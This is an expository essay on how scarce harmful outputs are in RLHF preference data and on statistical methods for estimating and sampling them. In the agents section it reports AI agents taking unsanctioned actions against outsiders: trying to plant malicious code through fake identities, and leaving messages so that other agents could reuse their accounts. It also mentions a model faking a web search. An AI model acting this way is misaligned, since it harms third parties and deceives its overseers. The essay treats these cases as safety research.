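# Sampling rare harmful behaviours for human preference data in reward modelling

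## Reward models and the sampling problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices and use it to score the language model's outputs during further training. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the method to control tasks. Chatbot developers now use it partly to make their models avoid harmful answers. But a model that already behaves fairly well produces few harmful answers, so people comparing its ordinary outputs seldom see one, and the reward model gets little evidence about what to penalise.

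A *comparison* is one human judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The *policy* is the model that produces the responses and that training then changes. The *reward model* is a model fitted to the comparisons.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

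For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model. At each turn the interface showed two responses, from either one model or two, and the worker chose one to continue the conversation. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices, regardless of strength.

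The usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores out of ten, which would carry more information, is that people in the 2017 experiments found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Comparisons are still noisy. When Anthropic's researchers relabelled a sample of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

A comparison also does not record whether either response was harmful, so the data look the same whether both were harmless or both were seriously harmful.

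The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's flat. The reward model gives a score of 2.0 to response A, a polite refusal, and 0.5 to response B, which explains how to force the lock. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts about an 82% chance that a person will prefer the refusal.

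The reward model is fitted by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If the person picks the refusal, the loss is 0.20. If the person picks the lock-forcing instructions, the loss is 1.70, and the correction to the two scores is about four and a half times as large. A comparison therefore changes the reward model very little if the model already predicts the result with confidence.

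The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. Comparisons determine how responses score relative to one another. If a kind of response never appears in any comparison, the data don't determine its relative score, which then depends on how the network extrapolates.

Once the reward model is fitted, the policy is trained to increase its score. Before using their model this way, Bai and colleagues compared its predicted probabilities with how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. The two matched very closely when the training data concerned helpfulness only, but the model was slightly under-confident when they mixed in data on harm. They trusted the scores only for responses like those in the training data. Some newer methods do without a separate reward model. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong,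 Shen and colleagues (2025) describe direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons and leaves the reward implicit. Such methods learn from the same comparisons, so a shortage of harmful examples affects them too.

### Harmful outputs and the base rate

A *harmful output* is a response that the developer does not want the policy to produce because it could cause damage or offence. Projects have defined such outputs differently. Bai and colleagues largely relied on crowdworkers' intuition, with toxic language and help in planning a bank robbery as examples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, used a language model to grade each response against a fixed instruction for each category of misbehaviour. A count of harmful outputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition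 used.

The *base rate* is the fraction of outputs that are harmful under a stated policy and a stated distribution of prompts. It depends on the prompts as well as the model, and people often make a mistake with practical consequences by quoting it for the model alone ("the model produces violent content once in 7,000 responses"). Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produces violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. On Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had previously drawn misbehaviour from a model, GPT-5.4's rate is 16.9%, more than 1,200 times as high.

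The rate of harmful content also depends on which model produces the responses. On the same Challenging Prompts, hateful content appeared in 15.9% of GPT-5.1's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues sensibly use notation that always specifies both the model that produced the responses and the deployment that supplied the conversations.

The base rate of harmful outputs in comparison data depends on the policy that generates the responses and the prompts that labellers see. Both can differ from the policy and prompts in public use. A developer can choose prompts that draw out harm, or sample from a policy with less safety training, and collect far more harmful outputs than a user would see.

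### The argument against random sampling

The case that randomly drawn outputs are a poor source of comparisons about harm rests on four premises:

1. Harmful outputs are rare under ordinary sampling.
2. A comparison teaches the reward model about harm mainly when the two responses differ in harm.
3. Human labels, not generated outputs, are the scarce resource.
4. The reward model must be right about harmful outputs even though they are rare.

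If all four premises hold, random sampling spends most of the labelling budget on comparisons that provide little of the information about harm that the reward model needs. Each premise can be disputed, and some are weaker than others.

The evidence that harmful behaviours are rare is strongest for released models on ordinary traffic. The figure of 13.7 in 100,000 is for a single category, and some behaviours are much rarer. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a method that replays past user conversations through a new model cannot reliably measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, even though it uses automated graders, which can read far more than any team of people. But a policy at the start of its safety training may misbehave much more often, and the argument is weaker for such a policy. The argument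 gets stronger as training succeeds, because each improvement in the policy removes some of the examples that would support the next one.

*Mixed pairs*, in which exactly one of the two responses is harmful, directly teach the reward model to score harmful responses below refusals. This largely follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. A person's choice between two harmless soup recipes changes the scores of recipes but not those of instructions for forcing a lock. A choice between two sets of lock-forcing instructions, one clearer than the other, may teach the reward model that clear instructions are better than muddled ones, or that detailed instructions are worse than vague ones, but neither lesson puts both sets below a refusal.

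Reward models may generalise from comparisons between harmless responses to harmful ones, but evidence from Bai and colleagues suggests that this is unreliable. What a reward model learns from one comparison affects its scores for other responses that share features with the two it saw. If people consistently prefer a courteous reply to a curt one, for example, the model might also score abuse lower. But Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data performed much worse than chance on the other kind. Training on helpfulness data had therefore changed how the models scored harmful responses, but in the wrong direction. A plausible explanation is that people asking for ordinary help prefer an answer to a refusal, and the reward model applies this preference to requests where refusal is right.

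Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label, as of 2026, at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of a judgement from a strong language model at less than one cent. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes large, high-quality sets of human comparisons as expensive and slow to collect. Generating a response takes roughly the same sort of computation as generating a judgement, so it should usually cost a small fraction of paying a person to read the response.

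Fifty thousand random comparisons contain 100,000 responses. At the GPT-5.4 rate for violence in ordinary traffic, about 14 would be violent. At one dollar a label, the developer pays about $3,650 for each violent response a labeller sees, and at ten dollars a label, about $36,500. The other comparisons still teach the reward model about helpfulness, style and the like, but this is a very expensive way to teach it about violence.

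If a model's judgement costs a hundredth of a person's, or less, the same price gap is also a reason to let models do the labelling and worry less about the human budget. Developers widely do this. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels have little noise and more bias. In judging harm, a developer would want human labels to catch such systematic errors. How scarce human labels really are therefore depends on how far a developer can trust a particular model to judge a particular harm.

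I expect a sceptic to attack the premise that the reward model must be right about rare outputs, and there is a serious argument against it.

The weakest premise is that the reward model must be right about outputs that hardly ever occur. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classes reward errors as benign when they fall on outputs that are improbable under the policy. Reinforcement learning updates the policy from the responses it samples, so a response that almost never comes up contributes almost nothing to the update, however inaccurately the reward model scores it. On this view, a developer whose policy produces violent content 14 times in 100,000 could leave the reward model unreliable on violence and lose little.

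However, a response is improbable only for a given policy, at one point in training, and on a given set of prompts. Training moves the policy towards higher scores, so a harmful response with an undeservedly high score becomes more likely each time it is sampled. Bai and colleagues found significant failures of robustness when training pushed towards much higher scores. A response that is rare across all traffic can also be common on the prompts that invite it, as the two GPT-5.4 figures for violence show. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* itself treats the effectiveness of a reward model as dependent on the policy. A developer who could guarantee that harmful outputs would stay improbable throughout training and on every prompt users send could drop this premise, but few developers can guarantee that.

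### Four ways round it

Developers have four ways to get more information about harm from the same number of human labels, and all of them give up random sampling. In *active selection*, the developer ranks candidate outputs or pairs by a computed score and has people label only the highest-ranked ones. For example, the developer might choose the queries with the highest expected value of information, as in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), or the pairs on which several reward models disagree, as in the 2017 experiments. In *screening*, the developer generates a large pool of outputs, runs a classifier or model judge over all of it, and has people label the outputs that look harmful. In *red-teaming*, people or other models search for prompts that make a model behave harmfully, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did for about 44,000 of their comparisons. The developer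 can also get harmful responses from a source other than ordinary sampling, such as a human writer or a model trained to misbehave, and pair each with a harmless response to the same prompt.

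## How often harmful outputs occur

The argument against random sampling assumes that harmful outputs are rare. Measurements support this for released models answering ordinary requests, where a single category of harm typically appears between a few times and about a hundred times in 100,000 responses. But rewording a request can raise the rate more than a thousandfold, and in one recent test AI agents misbehaved in 8% of their runs. The number of samples a developer needs therefore depends heavily on where the samples come from.

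### The arithmetic of random sampling

If each response independently has probability p of being harmful, it takes 1/p responses on average to get the first harmful one. When p is 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 responses.

Drawing 10,000 responses doesn't guarantee a harmful one, though. The chance that n responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, which here is about 37%. More than a third of developers who drew 10,000 responses would see no harm at all. Getting that chance down to 5% takes about 3/p responses, or 30,000. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, very slightly rounded up.)

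The same formula gives an upper bound on p when none of n sampled responses is harmful. The 95% upper bound is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 harmless responses, a developer can rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Measuring the rate of harmful responses takes far more responses than finding one harmful case. If a fraction p of responses are harmful, a sample of n responses contains np harmful ones on average, and that count typically varies by about √(np) between samples. The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 harmful responses, which requires sampling about 100/p responses, or a million if p is 1 in 10,000. About a third of such estimates would still be off by more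 than 10%. Getting within 10% nineteen times in twenty takes nearly four million responses.

Collecting preference data requires many harmful examples, but not a precise estimate of p. At this rate, obtaining 1,000 harmful responses takes about ten million draws.

Each prompt has its own *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled response to it shows the harmful behaviour. The base rate p in these formulas is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, or that one prompt in 10,000 produces harm every time and the rest never do. A developer who samples one response per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but they call for different strategies. In the first case no prompt is better than any other, while in the second a developer who finds a harmful prompt can draw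 as many harmful responses from it as they like.

### Rates in ordinary use

The best public figures for ordinary use come from OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method behind the GPT-5.4 violence rate. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of replies that grader models flag in a category to forecast that category's rate after release, then check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic once the model is out. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

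The table gives some of the rates they measured in GPT-5.4's real traffic, with the number of random responses that each rate implies.

| Category | Cases per 100,000 responses | Average wait for the first case (1/p) | Responses needed to measure the rate within 10% (100/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 910 | 91,000 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 2,600 | 260,000 |
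| Violence | 13.7 | 7,300 | 730,000 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 27,000 | 2.7 million |

The rates for all eleven categories of disallowed content add up to about 310 in 100,000, so at most about one response in 320 falls into any of them. A developer collecting examples of any kind of harm could therefore find them perhaps twenty times as fast as one looking for violence. But most would be sexual content or harassment, which might teach a reward model little about extremism.

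These figures cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They exclude business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. Someone planning serious misuse might well prefer one of the excluded routes. For the typical category, the rate also varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, though updates to the models' system prompts may explain some of this.

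OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be around 15 or 6.7. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, and estimate that a perfect replica would have cut the largest GPT-5.4 error to about 2.5 times.

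On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, and it was less accurate in 9 of 20 categories. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

Sampling noise is also a serious problem for the rarest categories. For extremism, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 4.6. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to replay, so a forecast of 1.3 corresponds to two or three flagged replies. One reply more or fewer would have changed the forecast by a third or more.

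OpenAI's stated limit of 1 in 200,000 messages applies to behaviours that someone is already looking for. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common to be found. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often if it occurs in about 1 in 35,000 conversations, which would produce about twenty cases on average. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

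### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can test a small sample of prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this likelihood, called the elicitation probability, for a few hundred prompts and used the highest values to predict the highest in a set up to hundreds of times as large.

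Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. If so, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. If these scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 prompts produces harm about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of the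 first 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

Across all sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Fitting a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores did much worse, giving forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

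In most of these tests, the behaviour was the model producing one exact sentence. The researchers chose this because they could calculate the sentence's probability from the model without sampling. But a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other wordings, so the probability of one sentence may be far below the probability that the model gives those instructions at all.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring harm. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword specific to the substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. I trust this result more than the larger experiment's, although a refusal can also contain a keyword.

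The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones, so they don't cover users who adapt their prompts to the model. And one or two unusual points can greatly change the slope of a line fitted to ten.

If harm is concentrated in a few prompts, a developer can get many harmful responses by sampling those prompts repeatedly. Jones and colleagues found that harm isn't always so concentrated. The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

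### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample each prompt once or a few times, which reveals very little about harmful answers that a prompt rarely produces. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available chat models on 313 plainly harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment and so gives one fixed answer. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request, and a judge model scored every answer for harm.

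| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the rates of harmful answers could still be very low. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests drew no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the elicitation probability for each of those requests is probably below 3 in 10,000.

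The wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and not trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording most likely to elicit one. This example is extreme because it compares the original with the worst of 25 versions. But a developer looking for harmful responses would want that version, and 25 rewordings take very little compute to produce.

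### Importance sampling

Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 8 million by counting harmful answers among 10,000. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, which means drawing from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then reweighting to recover its probability under the original one. They sampled from a second model, called the proposal, which is a modified copy of the target model that gives harmful answers more often. The estimate of the target's elicitation probability is

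(1/k) × the sum over the k sampled answers of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the target model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal would. The ratio p(x)/q(x) cancels out the proposal's bias towards harm.

Suppose the proposal produces 1,000 answers, 500 of them are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as probable under the proposal as under the target. Each harmful answer counts as 1/5,000 of a case, so the 500 add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, on average.

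Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

However, the comparison is weaker for smaller probabilities. The researchers compared their estimates with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. They also excluded requests with a count of zero. The agreement is therefore good evidence for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, but weak evidence for 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 samples are too few to check an estimate of 1 in 8 million. The researchers did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers under ordinary sampling, which supports the upper end of the range.

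The method can also fail without any visible sign. If the target gives a kind of harmful answer that the proposal almost never gives, a single sample from the proposal will probably contain no such answer, and the estimate will be too low. The formula is still exactly right on average over many repetitions, because such an answer gets a very large weight when it does appear.

### False alarms

Each model in this experiment produced more than three million answers, so the researchers had to rely on a judge model. When harmful answers are rare, even a very good judge's false alarms can account for most of the apparent harm. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Over 10,000 harmless answers to a single request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A perfectly safe model would then appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of the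 requests, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

Still, false alarms probably don't explain the whole table. Even if every flagged Olmo-3-7B answer were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would affect about 18% of requests for each of the other models too, far below the 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on every model's answers, which might not be true, because a model that discusses the topic at length while refusing gives the judge more to misread than one that declines in a sentence.

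The same problem affects the figures for ordinary traffic. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 response in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, most of the 13.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for violence. They used graders that OpenAI had validated, but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Importance sampling doesn't correct these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target's answers, rightly or wrongly.

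Missed cases distort low rates much less than false alarms do. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful answers lowers the estimate by a fifth, whereas a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 doubles the estimate when the true rate is also 1 in 10,000. False alarms are also easier to correct, because people can read the few answers the judge flagged. Showing in advance that a judge is accurate enough is harder. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require testing it on about 30,000 harmless answers and finding no false alarms.

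### Multilevel splitting

Another way to estimate a rare event's probability is to reach it in stages. *Multilevel splitting* writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(event given the last level).

An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. To estimate its probability, a researcher draws 1,000 samples, scores each by how close it comes to the event, and keeps the best 100. Small random changes to those 100 produce 900 new samples that also score at least as well as the worst of the 100. The researcher again keeps the best tenth, and repeats the process until enough samples reach the event.

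The whole procedure takes 3,700 samples in this example. Its relative error is about 19% in the ideal case, which direct sampling would need about 280,000 samples to match. The real error is larger because samples descended from the same survivor resemble one another.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a version of this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular word or word fragment being the model's top prediction for a random input, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They made their small changes to the model's internal activity instead of its input text, because earlier methods that searched over input text often found no cases and estimated the probability as zero.

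When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best existing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the existing method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

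In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to full-sized models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their system, RareTrap, only needs to send prompts and read responses. They looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and for responses that repeated themselves almost endlessly. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated the probability of an over-long response from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to be about 0.03%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was about 1.3%.

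Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed within the margin of error. But the prompts were 40-token strings that the system assembled from random numbers, using a second language model's vocabulary. Changing that second model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. The researchers rightly warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

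Neither project measured harm, and it is uncertain whether splitting would work for it. The method needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the event. Length has this property, since a 5,000-token response is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 500-token one. Harm often lacks it, since a curt refusal is no closer than a polite one to instructions for breaking into a flat. A judge model's harm score might rise gradually, but if it gives nearly every refusal a zero, the first stage has no basis for selecting among them. Before relying on splitting to find harmful outputs, researchers would have to show that selecting for a particular score leads towards harm.

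### Agents

An AI agent works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The natural unit for counting its harmful outputs is the whole run, and harm that is rare per step can be fairly common per run. If each step carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of harm, a run of 500 steps has about a 10% chance of including at least one harmful step.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, spread across seven models. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models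 did so in none of their 44 runs, for which the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of nearly 7% on their combined rate.

The test conditions made misbehaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

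The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. All the formulas in this section assume that one sample doesn't affect the next. If one agent's misbehaviour makes another's more likely, ten bad runs contain less information than ten independent ones, and the usual margin of error around 8%, roughly 4% to 15%, is too narrow.

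## What one comparison teaches about harm

A reward model learns about harm mainly from mixed pairs, in which one response is harmful and the other is not, and random sampling produces very few of them. If 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, 100,000 random comparisons contain about 20 mixed pairs. That is enough to show that people dislike harmful responses in general, but not how strongly they dislike each kind. If a few prompts cause all the harm, there may be no mixed pairs. People also tend to misjudge things they rarely see, so some of the labels will be wrong.

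### Counting mixed pairs

Suppose every response has the same probability p of being harmful. A pair is mixed if exactly one of its responses is harmful. Either response can be the harmful one, so the probability of a mixed pair is 2p(1 − p). For small p this is about 2p, so halving p roughly halves the number of mixed pairs.

The *harm penalty*, δ, is the number of points by which a harmless response outscores a harmful one that is equally good in every other way. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, and δ cancels out of that difference if both responses are harmful or both are harmless. In this simple model, only pairs with one harmful and one harmless response contain information about δ.

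How much information each one contains depends on s, the probability that a person prefers the safe response, which equals sigmoid(δ). Statisticians measure what one observation teaches about an unknown quantity by its *Fisher information*, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the outcome. If the person picks the safe response, the log-probability is log s, and its slope with respect to δ is 1 − s. If the person picks the harmful one, the slope is −s. The average of the squares is

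s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s).

With m mixed pairs, the standard error of the estimated penalty is about 1/√(m × s(1 − s)).

For a true penalty of 2, s is 0.88 and each mixed pair contributes about 0.105 units of information. The table shows what a developer gets from 100,000 random comparisons.

| Base rate p | Mixed pairs | Standard error of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0.69 |
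| 0.001 | 200 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1,980 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 18,000 | 0.02 |

A standard error of 0.69 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.65 to 3.35, which means that between 66% and 97% of people would prefer the safe response. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 at the lowest base rate would take about 4.8 million comparisons.

The formula also implies that a pair gives less information about the size of the penalty when the harm is more obvious. If the penalty is 4, about 98% of people choose the safe response, and each pair contains a sixth as much information as when the penalty is 2. This hardly matters in practice, because a developer who knows that nearly everyone rejects a response has little need for the exact penalty.

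Even at a penalty of 2, a few pairs are enough to show its direction. With 20 mixed pairs, the chance that labellers choose the harmful response in at least half of them is less than 1 in 10,000. So 20 pairs are arguably enough if the reward model only needs to learn that harm is bad.

The size of the penalty matters when harmful responses have other qualities that raise their scores. Suppose harmful answers are more detailed than refusals, and the reward model has learned from other comparisons that this detail is worth 1.2 points. With a true penalty of 2, the refusal should still score 0.8 points higher. But there is about an 8% chance that 5 or more of 20 labellers will choose the harmful response in pairs that are otherwise equal. The estimated penalty would then be 1.1 or less, and the harmful answer would outscore the refusal.

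The risk is greater if different kinds of harm need different penalties. Twenty mixed pairs split among ten kinds leave two for each. In about 22% of cases, at least one of the two labellers will pick the harmful response, and the estimate for that kind of harm will be zero or negative. A real reward model is unlikely to be this far off, because it starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text about what people consider harmful. The main uncertainty in this calculation is how much that prior knowledge reduces the need for mixed pairs.

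### When a few prompts cause most of the harm

So far every prompt has had the same chance of producing harm. In reality, elicitation probabilities vary enormously, and because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, this variation reduces the number of mixed pairs. If q is a prompt's elicitation probability and p is the average of q over all prompts, the chance of a mixed pair is

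2[p(1 − p) − Var(q)],

where Var(q) is the variance of q across prompts.

The table shows three ways of getting an average rate of 0.1%, with one comparison on each of 10,000 prompts. All three produce about 20 harmful responses.

| Where the harm comes from | Mixed pairs | Pairs with two harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | 20 | 0.01 |
| One prompt in 500 fails half the time | 10 | 5 |
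| One prompt in 1,000 always fails | 0 | 10 |

In the last case, labellers read 20 harmful responses, but the reward model learns nothing about the penalty for harm because none of those responses is compared with a safe response to the same prompt.

Concentrating harm in a few prompts reduces the number of mixed pairs (one harmful response and one harmless) only slightly, unless those prompts elicit harm very often. If a fraction p of all responses is harmful, and all the harm comes from prompts with the same elicitation probability q, the chance of a mixed pair is 2p(1 − q). For example, suppose all of GPT-5.4's violent responses in ordinary traffic came from prompts with an elicitation probability of 16.9%, its average on Challenging Prompts. The developer would then get about 17% fewer mixed pairs than if the harm were rare and spread evenly across prompts. The loss would be larger if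 that average combined some prompts that nearly always elicit harm with many that never do.

A theorem by Guo, Li and colleagues in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the idea that prompts with similar responses teach little, although it concerns direct preference optimisation rather than reward models. For each prompt, they sample pairs of responses and calculate the variance, across pairs, of the probability that the first response beats the second. They prove that the training update from a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of this variance. Their examples are "Are you an AI assistant?", which draws nearly identical answers, and "How to hack a computer?", which can draw both refusals and harmful instructions.

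In the simple model with a single harm penalty, their variance equals 2q(1 − q) × (s − 1/2)², which is the chance of a mixed pair multiplied by a constant. This variance is 2,500 times as large for a prompt that fails half the time as for one that fails once in 10,000 tries. But because of the cube root, the limit on the update is only about 14 times as large, so the theorem gives a much weaker result than the mixed-pair count.

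Guo and colleagues also found that, in one dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all the prompts. They judged the results with benchmarks of general answer quality, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about harm.

### Drawing more responses per prompt

Because responses are cheap to generate, a developer might draw k of them for each prompt instead of two and look for a mixed pair among them. The chance that the k responses include at least one harmful and one harmless response is

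1 − (1 − q)^k − q^k.

For the same 10,000 prompts, the table gives the number that would offer at least one mixed pair.

| Where the harm comes from | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | 20 | 100 | 950 |
| One prompt in 500 fails half the time | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| One prompt in 1,000 always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling more responses per prompt helps most when many prompts each have a small chance of producing a harmful response. When only 20 prompts can produce one, ten responses to each are enough to find a pair with one safe and one harmful response for nearly all of them. The developer should then use further computation on new prompts. If a prompt always produces harmful responses, the safe response has to come from another source.

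The prompts determine which of these cases is realistic. Angell and colleagues' tests on plainly harmful requests look more like the first row, since Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful answer to most requests but did so for very few under greedy decoding. For such requests, sampling more responses should produce many new mixed pairs.

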